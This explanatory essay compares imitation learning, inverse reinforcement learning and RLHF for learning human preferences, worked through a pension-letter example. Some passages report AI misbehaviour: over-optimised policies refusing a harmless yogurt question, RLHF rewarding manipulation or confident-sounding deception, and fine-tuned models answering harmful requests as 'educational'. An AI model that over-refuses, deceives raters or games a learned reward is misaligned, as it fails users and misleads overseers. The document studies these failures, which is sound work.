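# Which human preferences are easiest and hardest to learn by imitation, reward learning and RLHF

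## What do the methods learn from, and what makes a preference easy or hard to learn?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have three main ways to teach a system what people want. They can give it examples to copy, let it learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score, or ask people to judge its output and train it to produce output they rate more highly. The third method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of the early work used robots and computer games. Firms that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often use all three methods on the same model.

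These methods require different things from people. Someone who can't do a backflip can still pick the better of two attempts, and nobody has to judge a long division if a program can check it. How easy a preference is to learn therefore depends a lot on what kind of evidence people can give of it. Here, "preference" covers anything a person might want from a system's behaviour, from getting a total right to respecting a moral conviction. Richard Ngo, who compiled the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on making advanced AI do what people intend, asked students in 2022 which types of human preference these techniques can learn most easily and which would be hardest.

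An assistant that writes a letter advising a saver on a pension has to satisfy at least five preferences, and no single method is good at learning all of them. The letter should have the right tone, get its sums right and be easy to follow. The advice should also leave the saver comfortable in twenty years' time, which nobody can tell from reading it. And the assistant has to take a position on whether the pension fund should hold tobacco shares, which is a question of values.

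### What goes in and what comes out

Developers ultimately want a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or word. Today, the policy is usually a neural network.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct method. It trains the policy to predict what a person did in demonstrations, which are records of that person doing the task. For the pension assistant, the demonstrations are savers' questions and the letters that good advisers wrote in reply. The model learns to predict each next word of those letters until its own resemble them. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. The training uses no score, and nothing in the letters marks which features the adviser cared about and which were habit. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the supply of good examples limits this method, because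 the policy may choose badly where human behaviour is missing from the data or poor.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it does need a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome or an action was. Sometimes a program can compute the reward. For example, the assistant writes several letters, and the program recalculates the projected pension and gives each letter a one if its figure matches and a zero if it doesn't. Training then makes whatever led to a one more likely. The method takes a supply of questions and a checking program and again produces a policy, though this one may have learned ways to reach the right figure that no adviser showed it. The human contribution is the check, and the policy learns nothing from it about anything the check leaves out.

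Inverse reinforcement learning 
works from behaviour, as cloning does, but produces a reward that would explain what a person did. From an adviser's past recommendations, it might infer how much growth the adviser would give up to avoid a bad year, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that trade-off. The trade-off also applies to savers unlike any the adviser has met. The drawback is that several quite different rewards usually explain the same behaviour.

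RLHF starts from people's judgements of the system's own output. Raters see two versions of the letter and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward for training the policy. Using a reward model reduces how much output people have to rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters compared video clips one or two seconds long and had to look at less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

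*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this arrangement as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. A rater can prefer one pension letter to another without knowing which paragraph made the difference, because working that out is left to the training algorithm. An adviser who writes a letter as a demonstration must already know what makes a letter better.

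Reward learning means estimating a reward from human data of any kind, so it includes inverse reinforcement learning and the part of RLHF that fits the reward model. It excludes cloning, which never estimates a reward, and training on a computed reward, because somebody wrote that reward down instead of estimating it from human data.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how much the two kinds of reward learning have in common by treating every piece of human feedback as a choice, made more or less sensibly, from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown. In a demonstration, they are everything the person could have done instead. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running. The adviser who writes a letter and the rater who picks one are therefore both supplying evidence about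 the same hidden reward. The demonstration can provide more evidence because it rules out more alternatives, but it is riskier to rely on because nobody wrote those alternatives down, and the adviser may never have considered most of them.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) excludes pure inverse reinforcement learning because demonstrators don't respond to the system as it learns. Yu and colleagues use "reward model" even for a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related, and attributes this to the engineering route by which RLHF came to work. Lambert also warns that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement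 learning but a moral principle in discussions of ethics, which is the sense that applies to the tobacco question.

### Six properties of a preference

The pension letter brings out six properties that affect which method has a chance.

A preference is *demonstrable* when a person can show how to satisfy it. For example, an experienced adviser can't easily define a reassuring but honest tone but can readily write in one. Demonstrating a preference requires someone who can do the task well, and sometimes nobody can. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's, which no person can steer convincingly through the task.

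A preference is *checkable* when a program can test whether the output satisfies it, as with the letter's arithmetic. Checking can be much easier than doing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example, and also describes the opposite case, an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Checkability is a property of a particular preference, not of a whole subject such as mathematics. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers people accepted on a mathematics question site. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, programs that tested correctness reached at most 0.55. Criteria put into words, such as a brief argument without jumps, reached about 0.65. The programs may have been poor at spotting errors in informal mathematics. More likely, people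 who ask for help with a proof want to understand it, and a correct answer doesn't always help them do that.

A preference is *recognisable* when a person can look at a result and tell whether it satisfies the preference. The saver can tell whether the letter is clear, even if they could never have written it. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Readers can choose between them even though there is no correct answer as to which is better.

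RLHF relies on outputs being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike and colleagues explicitly assume is true for many tasks. They make an exception for outputs that are only a yes or a no, because judging these takes as much knowledge as producing them. Similarly, if a letter only told a saver to transfer their pension, a rater would have nothing in the letter to judge the advice by. They argue that asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier than production again, since an explanation is usually easier to assess than to write. That seems right for honest explanations.

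The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the result that people care about. It is short for tone and arithmetic, because everything relevant is on the page, but twenty years for the saver's eventual income. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. A preference with a long horizon can still be clear. A program could detect that someone had run out of money at eighty, but the information would arrive far too late to train the assistant that wrote the letter.

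Preferences are also *shared* or *disputed*. Two raters will agree that a sum is wrong, but they may disagree about whether a fund should hold tobacco shares. One may object to the industry on principle, while the other wants the best return and thinks the rest is none of the fund's business. A program can still check a fund for tobacco holdings in a second, but it can't settle whether they belong there or who should decide. Leike and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside. Their proposal concerns one system and one user, and they leave open whose preferences should count and how to trade them off.

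Finally, a preference can be stable, or it can change on reflection. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated a few cases across sessions spread over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to an identical case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when some considerations favored one patient and some the other. Some of these changes are presumably due to tiredness. Others may reflect a better view, which a system ought to learn. A method that learns from choices alone can't tell the two apart, because the recorded choices look the same.

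Raters' standards can also change during training. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters who could name their own criteria went from coarse complaints to perfectionist ones as the robot improved. The people who judged the pension assistant's first clumsy letters might well hold its later ones to a standard that their early comparisons didn't reflect.

### Three senses of "easy"

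People who call a preference easy to learn can mean that it takes little data, that what the system learns carries over to new cases, or that the result holds up under strong optimisation. A preference is often easy in one of these senses but not in the others, so it helps to know which one a given experiment measured.

When demonstrations exist, a model can learn a lot from relatively few of them. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes a test in which a model diagnoses why another model's training failed and a program grades the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating worked examples, even though the answers could be checked automatically. After 1,200 examples, the model scored 0.785 out of 1 on the hard cases. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the untrained starting point moved the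 score only from 0.311 to 0.314, though so few steps show little about what longer training would achieve. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after the worked examples produced no detectable gain on familiar cases and a gain of only about 0.003 on unfamiliar ones.

One model can also need more data than another to learn the same preference. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics and science in earlier training, learned both from scarce or noisy feedback. Llama models without that background soon stopped improving and failed on new problems, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

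The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) became a popular slogan that year. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, RL is reinforcement learning, and "generalizes" here means that what a model learns carries over to new situations. In that study, models trained by reinforcement learning coped with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuned models struggled. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that such comparisons are uneven. In their own set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while fine-tuning saw one correct solution. When they evened this out by giving fine-tuning about 138,000 examples, including many with wrong final answers, its training carried over to reasoning outside mathematics about as well as reinforcement learning's did. With the best mixture of examples, fine-tuning did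 better.

So the slogan doesn't hold as a general rule. The same result is weaker evidence that copying people is enough, because models wrote all of the examples, and a model already improved by reinforcement learning wrote nine-tenths of the best mixture.

How well training transfers to other tasks also depends on what the reward covers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. Training on ordinary chat with a reward model raised the score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, almost matching the 79.8 reached by training on mathematics with an answer checker. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. On a test of open-ended conversation, training on checked mathematics raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on chat raised it to 61.2%. Another language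 model judged this test, so the win rates are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer, though the gap persisted on a second conversation test after a correction for length and formatting.

The same experiments show that a preference can be easy to learn in one sense and hard in another. Correct answers took fewer prompts to teach than good conversation, but training on conversation carried over more to other tasks. Most of the gain in mathematics and code came from the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as prompts were added. A pension assistant trained only on arithmetic would probably write somewhat better letters than before, but much worse ones than an assistant rewarded for good letters.

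Surviving hard optimisation is the most demanding sense of learning a preference, and the one that small tests are most likely to miss. A reward model only approximates what raters want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a policy trained too hard against that approximation can find outputs that score well but that people don't like. In this failure, called over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off or falls.

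In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with heavy weight on a learned reward for harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a separate one, kept out of training, penalised them. Nobody who compared answers for harmfulness wanted such refusals. The preference they expressed was ordinary, and the reward model's version of it failed only when a policy was optimised against it.

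A more everyday example is that people often favour longer answers, and reward models learn to favour them too, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). This does little harm in a single comparison, since the longer pension letter may really be more helpful, but under sustained training it could turn one page of advice into six.

Researchers mostly test a reward model by measuring how often it ranks a fixed set of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that this accuracy may mislead, because in training the reward model scores the policy's own outputs, which can look quite different from the test answers. Good agreement with raters on the fixed set is evidence that a preference is easy to learn from the data, but it doesn't test whether the reward model still works when a policy is optimised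 against it.

Computed rewards hold up better, but only for what they check. No amount of training lets an assistant earn the reward for a correct total without stating that total. Its reasoning may still not support the answer, as often happened with the Llama models that stopped improving early. If the saver also needs to follow the working, that is a separate preference, which the check on the total does not measure.

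### A claim to test

The notes to Ngo's course describe a trade-off between power and safety among the methods. Behavioural cloning gives a system the fewest incentives to misbehave but is the hardest to extend beyond human ability. RLHF can extend further beyond it because it can reward unexpected behaviour that turns out well, but it also rewards manipulation and deception when they work. Inverse reinforcement learning might apply even to tasks that people can't evaluate, but the theoretical case for it depends on "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality".

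The pension office example offers a plausible explanation for each part. A cloned assistant isn't trained to maximize a score, so its training doesn't reward flattering the saver, and it will advise about as well as the advisers it copied. Under RLHF, raters may prefer letters that sound confident about the stock market, which would train the assistant to write them. If an adviser moves everyone into cash after a crash, an inverse method has to infer whether the adviser values safety or panicked, and the two interpretations lead to very different advice for the next saver.

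There is room to doubt all three parts of the comparison. A policy with no incentive to misbehave can still behave badly, since one cloned from advisers who push high-fee funds will push them too. The limit on cloning may come more from the demonstrators than from the method, as the fine-tuning results of Hou and colleagues suggest, in which case the question is where to find better examples. How often RLHF rewards deception should depend on how much the rater can check, and a letter's tone is easier to check than its forecast. An inverse method might need only a rough model of human error if the stakes were low or there were plenty of behaviour to learn from. According to the notes, deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of 2022, but that judgement doesn't apply to later models. The comparison also omits training on a computed reward, which has produced a good part of the recent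 progress in reasoning.

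## What can be learned by copying demonstrations?

While a cloned pension assistant trains, all that counts is how well it predicts what an adviser did. In symbols, training adjusts the policy π to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation the demonstrator faced at one step, a is the action they took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum runs over every step of every demonstration. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one (*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, 2026).

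Suppose a saver wrote in after a market fall and the adviser replied, "Your pension has time to recover." In one training step, the model processes the question and the reply as far as "to", then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary coming next. If "recover" gets 0.3, the loss at that position is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. If it gets 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program calculates the loss at every position in the reply this way and adds up the losses. It then changes each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the total. Next time, "recover" might get 0.31. Real training uses many examples per step. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 worked solutions per step, and took 640 steps to go through about 20,000 of them eight times.

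During training, the model predicts each word from the adviser's preceding words, even where it would have written something else. When it writes to real savers, it has to continue from its own words.

### How small errors add up

If the assistant writes an odd third sentence, its letter may no longer resemble any that the advisers wrote. The assistant's training is then a poor guide to what should come next, so further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

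Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a task that takes 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it loses one step per mistake, or 0.1 steps per run on average. If it never recovers, it loses every step from the first mistake to the end. About one run in ten contains a mistake, on average roughly halfway through, so this policy loses about 5 steps per run. Over 200 steps, the policy that recovers loses 0.2 steps and the one that doesn't loses about 19.

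Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on the damage, which grows with the square of the horizon:

J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a policy over the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator reached. In the 100-step example, the formula gives a maximum extra cost of 10, about twice the actual extra cost of the policy that never recovers. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps, but it grows much more slowly where mistakes are easy to correct.

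More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because good demonstrators rarely need to recover from mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person drive a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space. The cloned driver kept falling off even with extra laps, because the laps were all very similar and taught it little about recovering from its own mistakes. They also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of how to get away from one and often got stuck against it.

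Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also trains the learner on situations its own mistakes lead to. The first policy trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The next policy trains on both the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track.

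With enough rounds, DAgger limits the extra loss to roughly uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the learner reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

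DAgger also needs an expert who stays available during training and can make sense of strange situations. For example, if an assistant were learning to write letters from an adviser, the adviser would have to read the assistant's worst half-finished letters and write the next sentence of each.

### When longer tasks are harder to copy

Plain cloning was still the more common method, partly because repeatedly consulting experts is expensive. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that cloning can do much better than the squared formula suggests.

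The worked example assumed that the error rate stays at 0.001 per step however long the task is, so doubling the length nearly doubles the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run. Under their conditions, Foster and colleagues put a limit on that chance that depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of policies the model could have learned, but not on the length of the task. Roughly speaking, a longer demonstration also contains more evidence about the rule the demonstrator was following.

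For the loss not to grow with the horizon, training must use the log-probability objective given above, and the model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy and use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The total reward at stake must also stay the same as the task gets longer, for instance because only the finished letter's correctness matters. If every step earns its own reward and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss grows in proportion to the length. If the demonstrator's choices also vary at random, the number of demonstrations required can still grow with the square of the length.

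In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task, but the demonstrators were trained policies, not people. The condition that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy may well fail for human advisers. An adviser might have written a cautious letter because of a phone call with the saver, and a model trained only on the correspondence can't learn a rule that depends on the call.

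The problem is worse for robots. A language model can reproduce the adviser's exact word, but steering angles and forces vary continuously, so a cloned movement is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some tasks of this kind the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by a tenth at every step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Doubling the length to 200 steps multiplies it by nearly 14,000 again, whereas under the squared formula it would only quadruple the loss.

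The result applies to learners that see only demonstrations and don't know in advance how the system responds to their actions. It also assumes that the cloned policy is smooth, so that a small change in the situation produces a small change in the action, and that any randomness in the policy is the same in every situation. The exponential growth can occur even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses demonstrations that fit two different systems, where the corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

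More complicated policies can avoid exponential growth in error when the system is stable. Plain cloning can also avoid it when the expert keeps the system steady and the demonstrations happen to cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system may be unstable and the learner has only the expert's ordinary runs, no method can rule it out.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (July 2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* why two common practices in robotics help. In the first, the policy chooses a block of actions and carries out the whole block before observing the situation again. This prevents the exponential growth of errors if the system is stable without any feedback and the block is long enough. Predicting a block but carrying out only its first action doesn't give the same protection. Robot arms often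 meet the stability condition because a built-in controller steadies them as they move to each commanded position.

If the system isn't stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change. While the expert performs the task, a program adds small random disturbances to their actions in some of the runs and records the actions the expert intended. The policy then trains on both the disturbed and undisturbed runs. This works if the system and the expert both respond smoothly and the expert can bring the system back under control. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require going back to the expert once training has begun. People can therefore teach a manual skill by demonstration, but they may also have to demonstrate how to recover from disturbances.

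### What demonstrations carry well

Demonstrations work well for preferences that are easier to act on than to describe, like the adviser's reassuring tone. Foster and colleagues mention grasping with a robot hand, which is easy to show but hard to write a reward for. An adviser may also follow office habits without noticing them, such as answering a question before explaining the answer. Tone and habits appear throughout a letter, so even a small collection of letters contains many examples of them.

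LIMA, an influential 2023 study, reached a similar conclusion about language models. According to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, LIMA found that fine-tuning acts as a "format teacher", giving the model's answers the desired form while relying on abilities the model already has. In the later paper's own experiments, a model needed some fine-tuning to settle the format of its answers before reinforcement learning could improve them.

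*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn the style of another model's answers without gaining its abilities. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, most of them from conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation organized its answer as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

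Adding more conversations didn't help, though starting from a larger model did. Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. Training on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one test of factual knowledge brought accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's.

If a pension firm trains an assistant on a few thousand good letters, the assistant may sound like an experienced adviser long before it can advise as well as one, and savers who read its letters may not notice the difference.

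### What demonstrations leave out

A cloned policy scores best when it does exactly what the demonstrator did. Foster and colleagues also measure success against the demonstrator, whom they don't assume to be particularly good. If no adviser can work out the best retirement date for someone with five small pensions, the advisers' letters won't contain it. An assistant trained on those letters might still do better than any one adviser by being more consistent, or by combining what several of them know. Better demonstrators would help, but something other than copying must have made them better.

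Cloning also doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. Writing £12,000 instead of £21,000 may add no more to the training loss than writing "Best wishes" instead of "Kind regards". The adviser may have spent an hour on the figure and a second on the sign-off, but the letter doesn't show it. The original form of DAgger has the same limitation. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action's consequences are. They developed a version that uses this information, but somebody has to supply it.

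A demonstration also doesn't show why the demonstrator acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives by itself, the light doesn't come on until it brakes, so it fails to brake when it should. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on what is happening on the road, and it drives well.

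Adding a record of the previous action to what a policy could see caused the same effect, called causal confusion, in several simple control tasks and games. Policies with this record needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never did as well, even though the extra information should have made the tasks easier. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra information was better at predicting demonstrations kept out of training, but worse at playing.

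"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports earlier results from a driving simulator, where a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that couldn't, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average. A developer who picks the cloned policy that best predicts held-out demonstrations may therefore pick the worse driver.

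To deal with this, de Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could act on any subset of its inputs, then worked out which subset to trust. They either asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions, or ran the policy with different subsets and observed the reward. Both methods rely on information that the original demonstrations didn't contain.

Causal confusion is still a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that associate movements with the camera's position and ignore the instruction. Most cases have needed a separate fix. The general remedy is to ask the expert during training, as DAgger does, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

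A pension assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose advisers recommend cash to people close to retirement, who also tend to write more formal letters. An assistant trained to copy the advisers could learn to recommend cash to anyone who writes formally. That rule would fit the old correspondence well, but it would give the same advice to a thirty-year-old who writes formally. Inverse reinforcement learning would start from the same correspondence, so it would face the same ambiguity.

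### Does a copied skill carry over?

The slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which tested models on rules that changed after training. In a card game, models had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning cut it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, models trained with compass directions and were tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct moves from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

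The navigation result is more revealing because the starting model could already use "left" and "right" quite well, and it lost almost all of that ability by copying examples that used only compass directions.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar pattern on other tasks. When they trained models to the same standard on a new task, fine-tuning damaged earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning did. The damage depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. Reinforcement learning tends to move those answers less because it trains the model on its own attempts. But fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did no more damage than reinforcement learning. In a small image-recognition task, fine-tuning did even less damage when the researchers chose the correct answers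 closest to the model's original behaviour.

Which examples a model copies seems to matter more than the fact that it learns by copying. Hou and colleagues found that fine-tuning could match reinforcement learning when it used larger sets of examples, and that the source of the examples also mattered. When each problem had only one solution, what the model learned from solutions by a version of itself carried over to other subjects better than what it learned from a stronger model's solutions. Larger sets also included more of the unusual ways to solve a problem, which probably explains part of their advantage. Letters by human advisers may work less well as examples because they can differ a lot from anything the model would have written.

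Reinforcement learning still performs better in some recent comparisons. It consistently beat fine-tuning at legal translation in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that it made models less likely to repeat common training patterns when a task required a new combination of familiar parts.

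Ren and colleagues found that some of fine-tuning's apparent failures came from stopping too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics solutions written by another model, which included that model's long working as well as its answers. After one pass through the solutions, the trained model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and was worse at some tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test.

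Even training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model had probably learned habits such as checking a result and backtracking after a mistake. Weaker models trained on the same mathematics solutions gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers. Like the ChatGPT imitations, they seem to have copied how good work looks without learning to do it.

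The same training also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Some of them reasoned that a request was "for educational purposes" and then answered it. The training examples were mathematics solutions and demonstrated neither behavior. A firm that fine-tunes an assistant on pension letters should therefore check whether it still refuses the requests it used to refuse, even if none of the letters involve refusals.

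## Can a person's goals be inferred from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. If a taxi driver crosses the same bridge every morning, a policy cloned from that driver learns to cross the bridge, which is no use when the bridge is closed. A system that inferred that the driver wants a short trip with few awkward turns could use a map to find another route.

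The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions is that the reward can still apply when the surroundings change. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change, such as actions going wrong more often, will probably make a copied policy unusable but does not change the reward. The reward may need extending to situations that didn't exist before. The system also has to know what its actions will do in the new surroundings, since a reward only measures how good the results are.

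In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) make the same case with highway driving. Traffic differs on every trip, so repeating an expert's exact movements wouldn't work. Good drivers balance a safe distance, a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted they could write down how much weight each deserved, so their method estimates the weights from demonstrations.

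### Turning routes into a reward

The best-known way to do this is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It describes each route by a list of counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The probability that a driver takes route ζ is

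P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) is the list of counts, and θ lists a weight for each count. The route's reward, θ · f(ζ), is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the available routes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. "Maximum entropy" means that, among all the probability distributions that reproduce the drivers' average counts, the method uses the one closest to making all routes equally likely.

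Training adjusts the weights to make the observed routes as probable as possible. For example, suppose two routes are identical except that one includes a hard left turn, and drivers avoid the turn on 73% of their trips. With the weight for hard left turns at zero, the model predicts an average of 0.5 such turns per trip, but the drivers average only 0.27. The training program lowers the weight in proportion to the difference, recalculates the predicted average, and repeats this until the two averages match, at a weight of about −1. If the drivers had avoided the turn on 90% of trips, the weight would be about −2.2.

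Occasional "wrong" choices show how strong a preference is. If drivers never took a particular turn, we could infer that they disliked it, but not how much.

Ziebart and colleagues modeled route choice using over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers, describing each route with 22 counts of its features. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route based on road speeds. The drivers seem to have cared about something besides speed, though neither prediction accounted for traffic on the day. A model can also predict routes well without identifying why drivers chose them.

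### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may hate turning. If the motorway is both the fastest and the straightest road, an observer can't tell which from the driver's routes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under many different rewards.

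*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. First, a reward that gives the same amount to everything makes every route optimal, so no amount of observing the driver can rule it out. Second, the choice of units is arbitrary. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to exactly the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This difference matters no more than counting in pence instead of pounds. Third, two rewards can differ in substance even though the observed behaviour is optimal under both, as in the motorway example.

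Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the reward chosen this way may still not match what the driver wanted.

The ambiguity does no harm if the aim is just to match an expert in the same surroundings. Abbeel and Ng's method does this without needing to find the expert's real weights. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert clearly does better. It then trains a policy on those weights and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, repeating these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead. By then, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same average counts as the expert, so it earns nearly the same reward whatever the real weights are.

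But that guarantee covers only the roads the expert drove on. In a city where the fastest road is full of turns, a system that wrongly inferred that the driver hates turning will take a slow road the driver would never have chosen. The ambiguity therefore causes errors in new situations, and handling those was the reason for learning a reward in the first place.

Watching the same person in several environments can reveal their goals. Amin and Singh proved that if an observer can choose any environment, and the person acts optimally in each, a few well-chosen environments identify the person's reward up to its units. The exception is someone indifferent to everything, who might do anything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are typically enough when the person's choices are noisy in the way the maximum-entropy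 formula describes, provided that their actions have sufficiently varied effects.

Such experiments are easier to arrange for drivers than for pension advisers, because an instructor can send a driver down a different road but a pension firm can't cause a market crash to see what its advisers recommend. Amin and Singh also consider observers who must choose environments from a fixed list. Choosing the environment expected to reveal the most at each stage comes fairly close to the best possible selection, but the observer still can't learn anything that trying every environment on the list wouldn't reveal.

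### A rational person, a perverse one and a creature of habit

All these results assume that people choose optimally, or nearly so with some random noise. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires some assumption about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could infer without assuming that people are rational.

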